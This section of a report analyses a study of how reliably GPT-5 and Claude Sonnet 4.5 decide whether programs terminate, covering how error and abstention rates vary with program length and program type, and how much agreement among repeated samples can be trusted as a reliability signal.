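### Longer programs and unfamiliar kinds of program

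The termination scores fell with program length for every model. Sultan and colleagues divided the programs into three groups of equal size by length, and also reported the average length of the programs behind each kind of answer:

| Answer | GPT-5, average tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.5, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | 4,422 | 4,367 |
| Wrong "terminates" | 13,492 | 6,802 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | 6,607 | 6,769 |
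| "Unknown" | 6,658 | 16,144 |

Claude abstained mainly on very long programs. The programs on which GPT-5 abstained were, on average, about half as long as those where it made its worst mistakes, so much of the risk remained despite its abstentions. But both models answered "unknown" so rarely that these averages may depend on a few programs.

Program length also affects the threshold for answering. Among the programs that GPT-5 correctly labelled "does not terminate", those with valid witnesses averaged 4,874 tokens and those with invalid witnesses averaged 10,356. The chance v of a valid witness is therefore probably lower for long programs. If v falls to 0.1, the model should answer "does not terminate" only when its probability of nontermination is above 0.994. A single threshold based on the average v of 41% would be too low for long programs and too high for short ones.

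GPT-5's failure rate also depended heavily on the kind of program. It was 1.3% on the largest group, which makes up about a quarter of the benchmark, and near zero on simple loops and recursion. On multi-threaded programs, which run several sequences of instructions at once, it was 15%, mostly because GPT-5 wrongly answered "does not terminate". It was 100% on one very small group based on the OpenSSL encryption library. These rates seem to include unusable answers as well as wrong ones.

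Multi-threaded programs are only about 6% of the benchmark, so they have little effect on the average reliability of agreement. A user who works only with such programs would face a very different error rate. Agreement would still be a good guide if the samples differed on most of the programs that GPT-5 gets wrong, but not if they all gave the same wrong answer. The study doesn't report agreement by kind of program.

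It also describes ten samples as the best compromise between too many abstentions and too many mistakes, apparently based on the same programs. The best number could differ for another family of programs. The 20 answers per program would be enough to examine this. One could group the programs by how many of the 20 answers match the majority answer, then compare the share of correct answers in each group, separately for multi-threaded programs, long programs and the rest.

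The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are not estimates for models current in autumn 2026.
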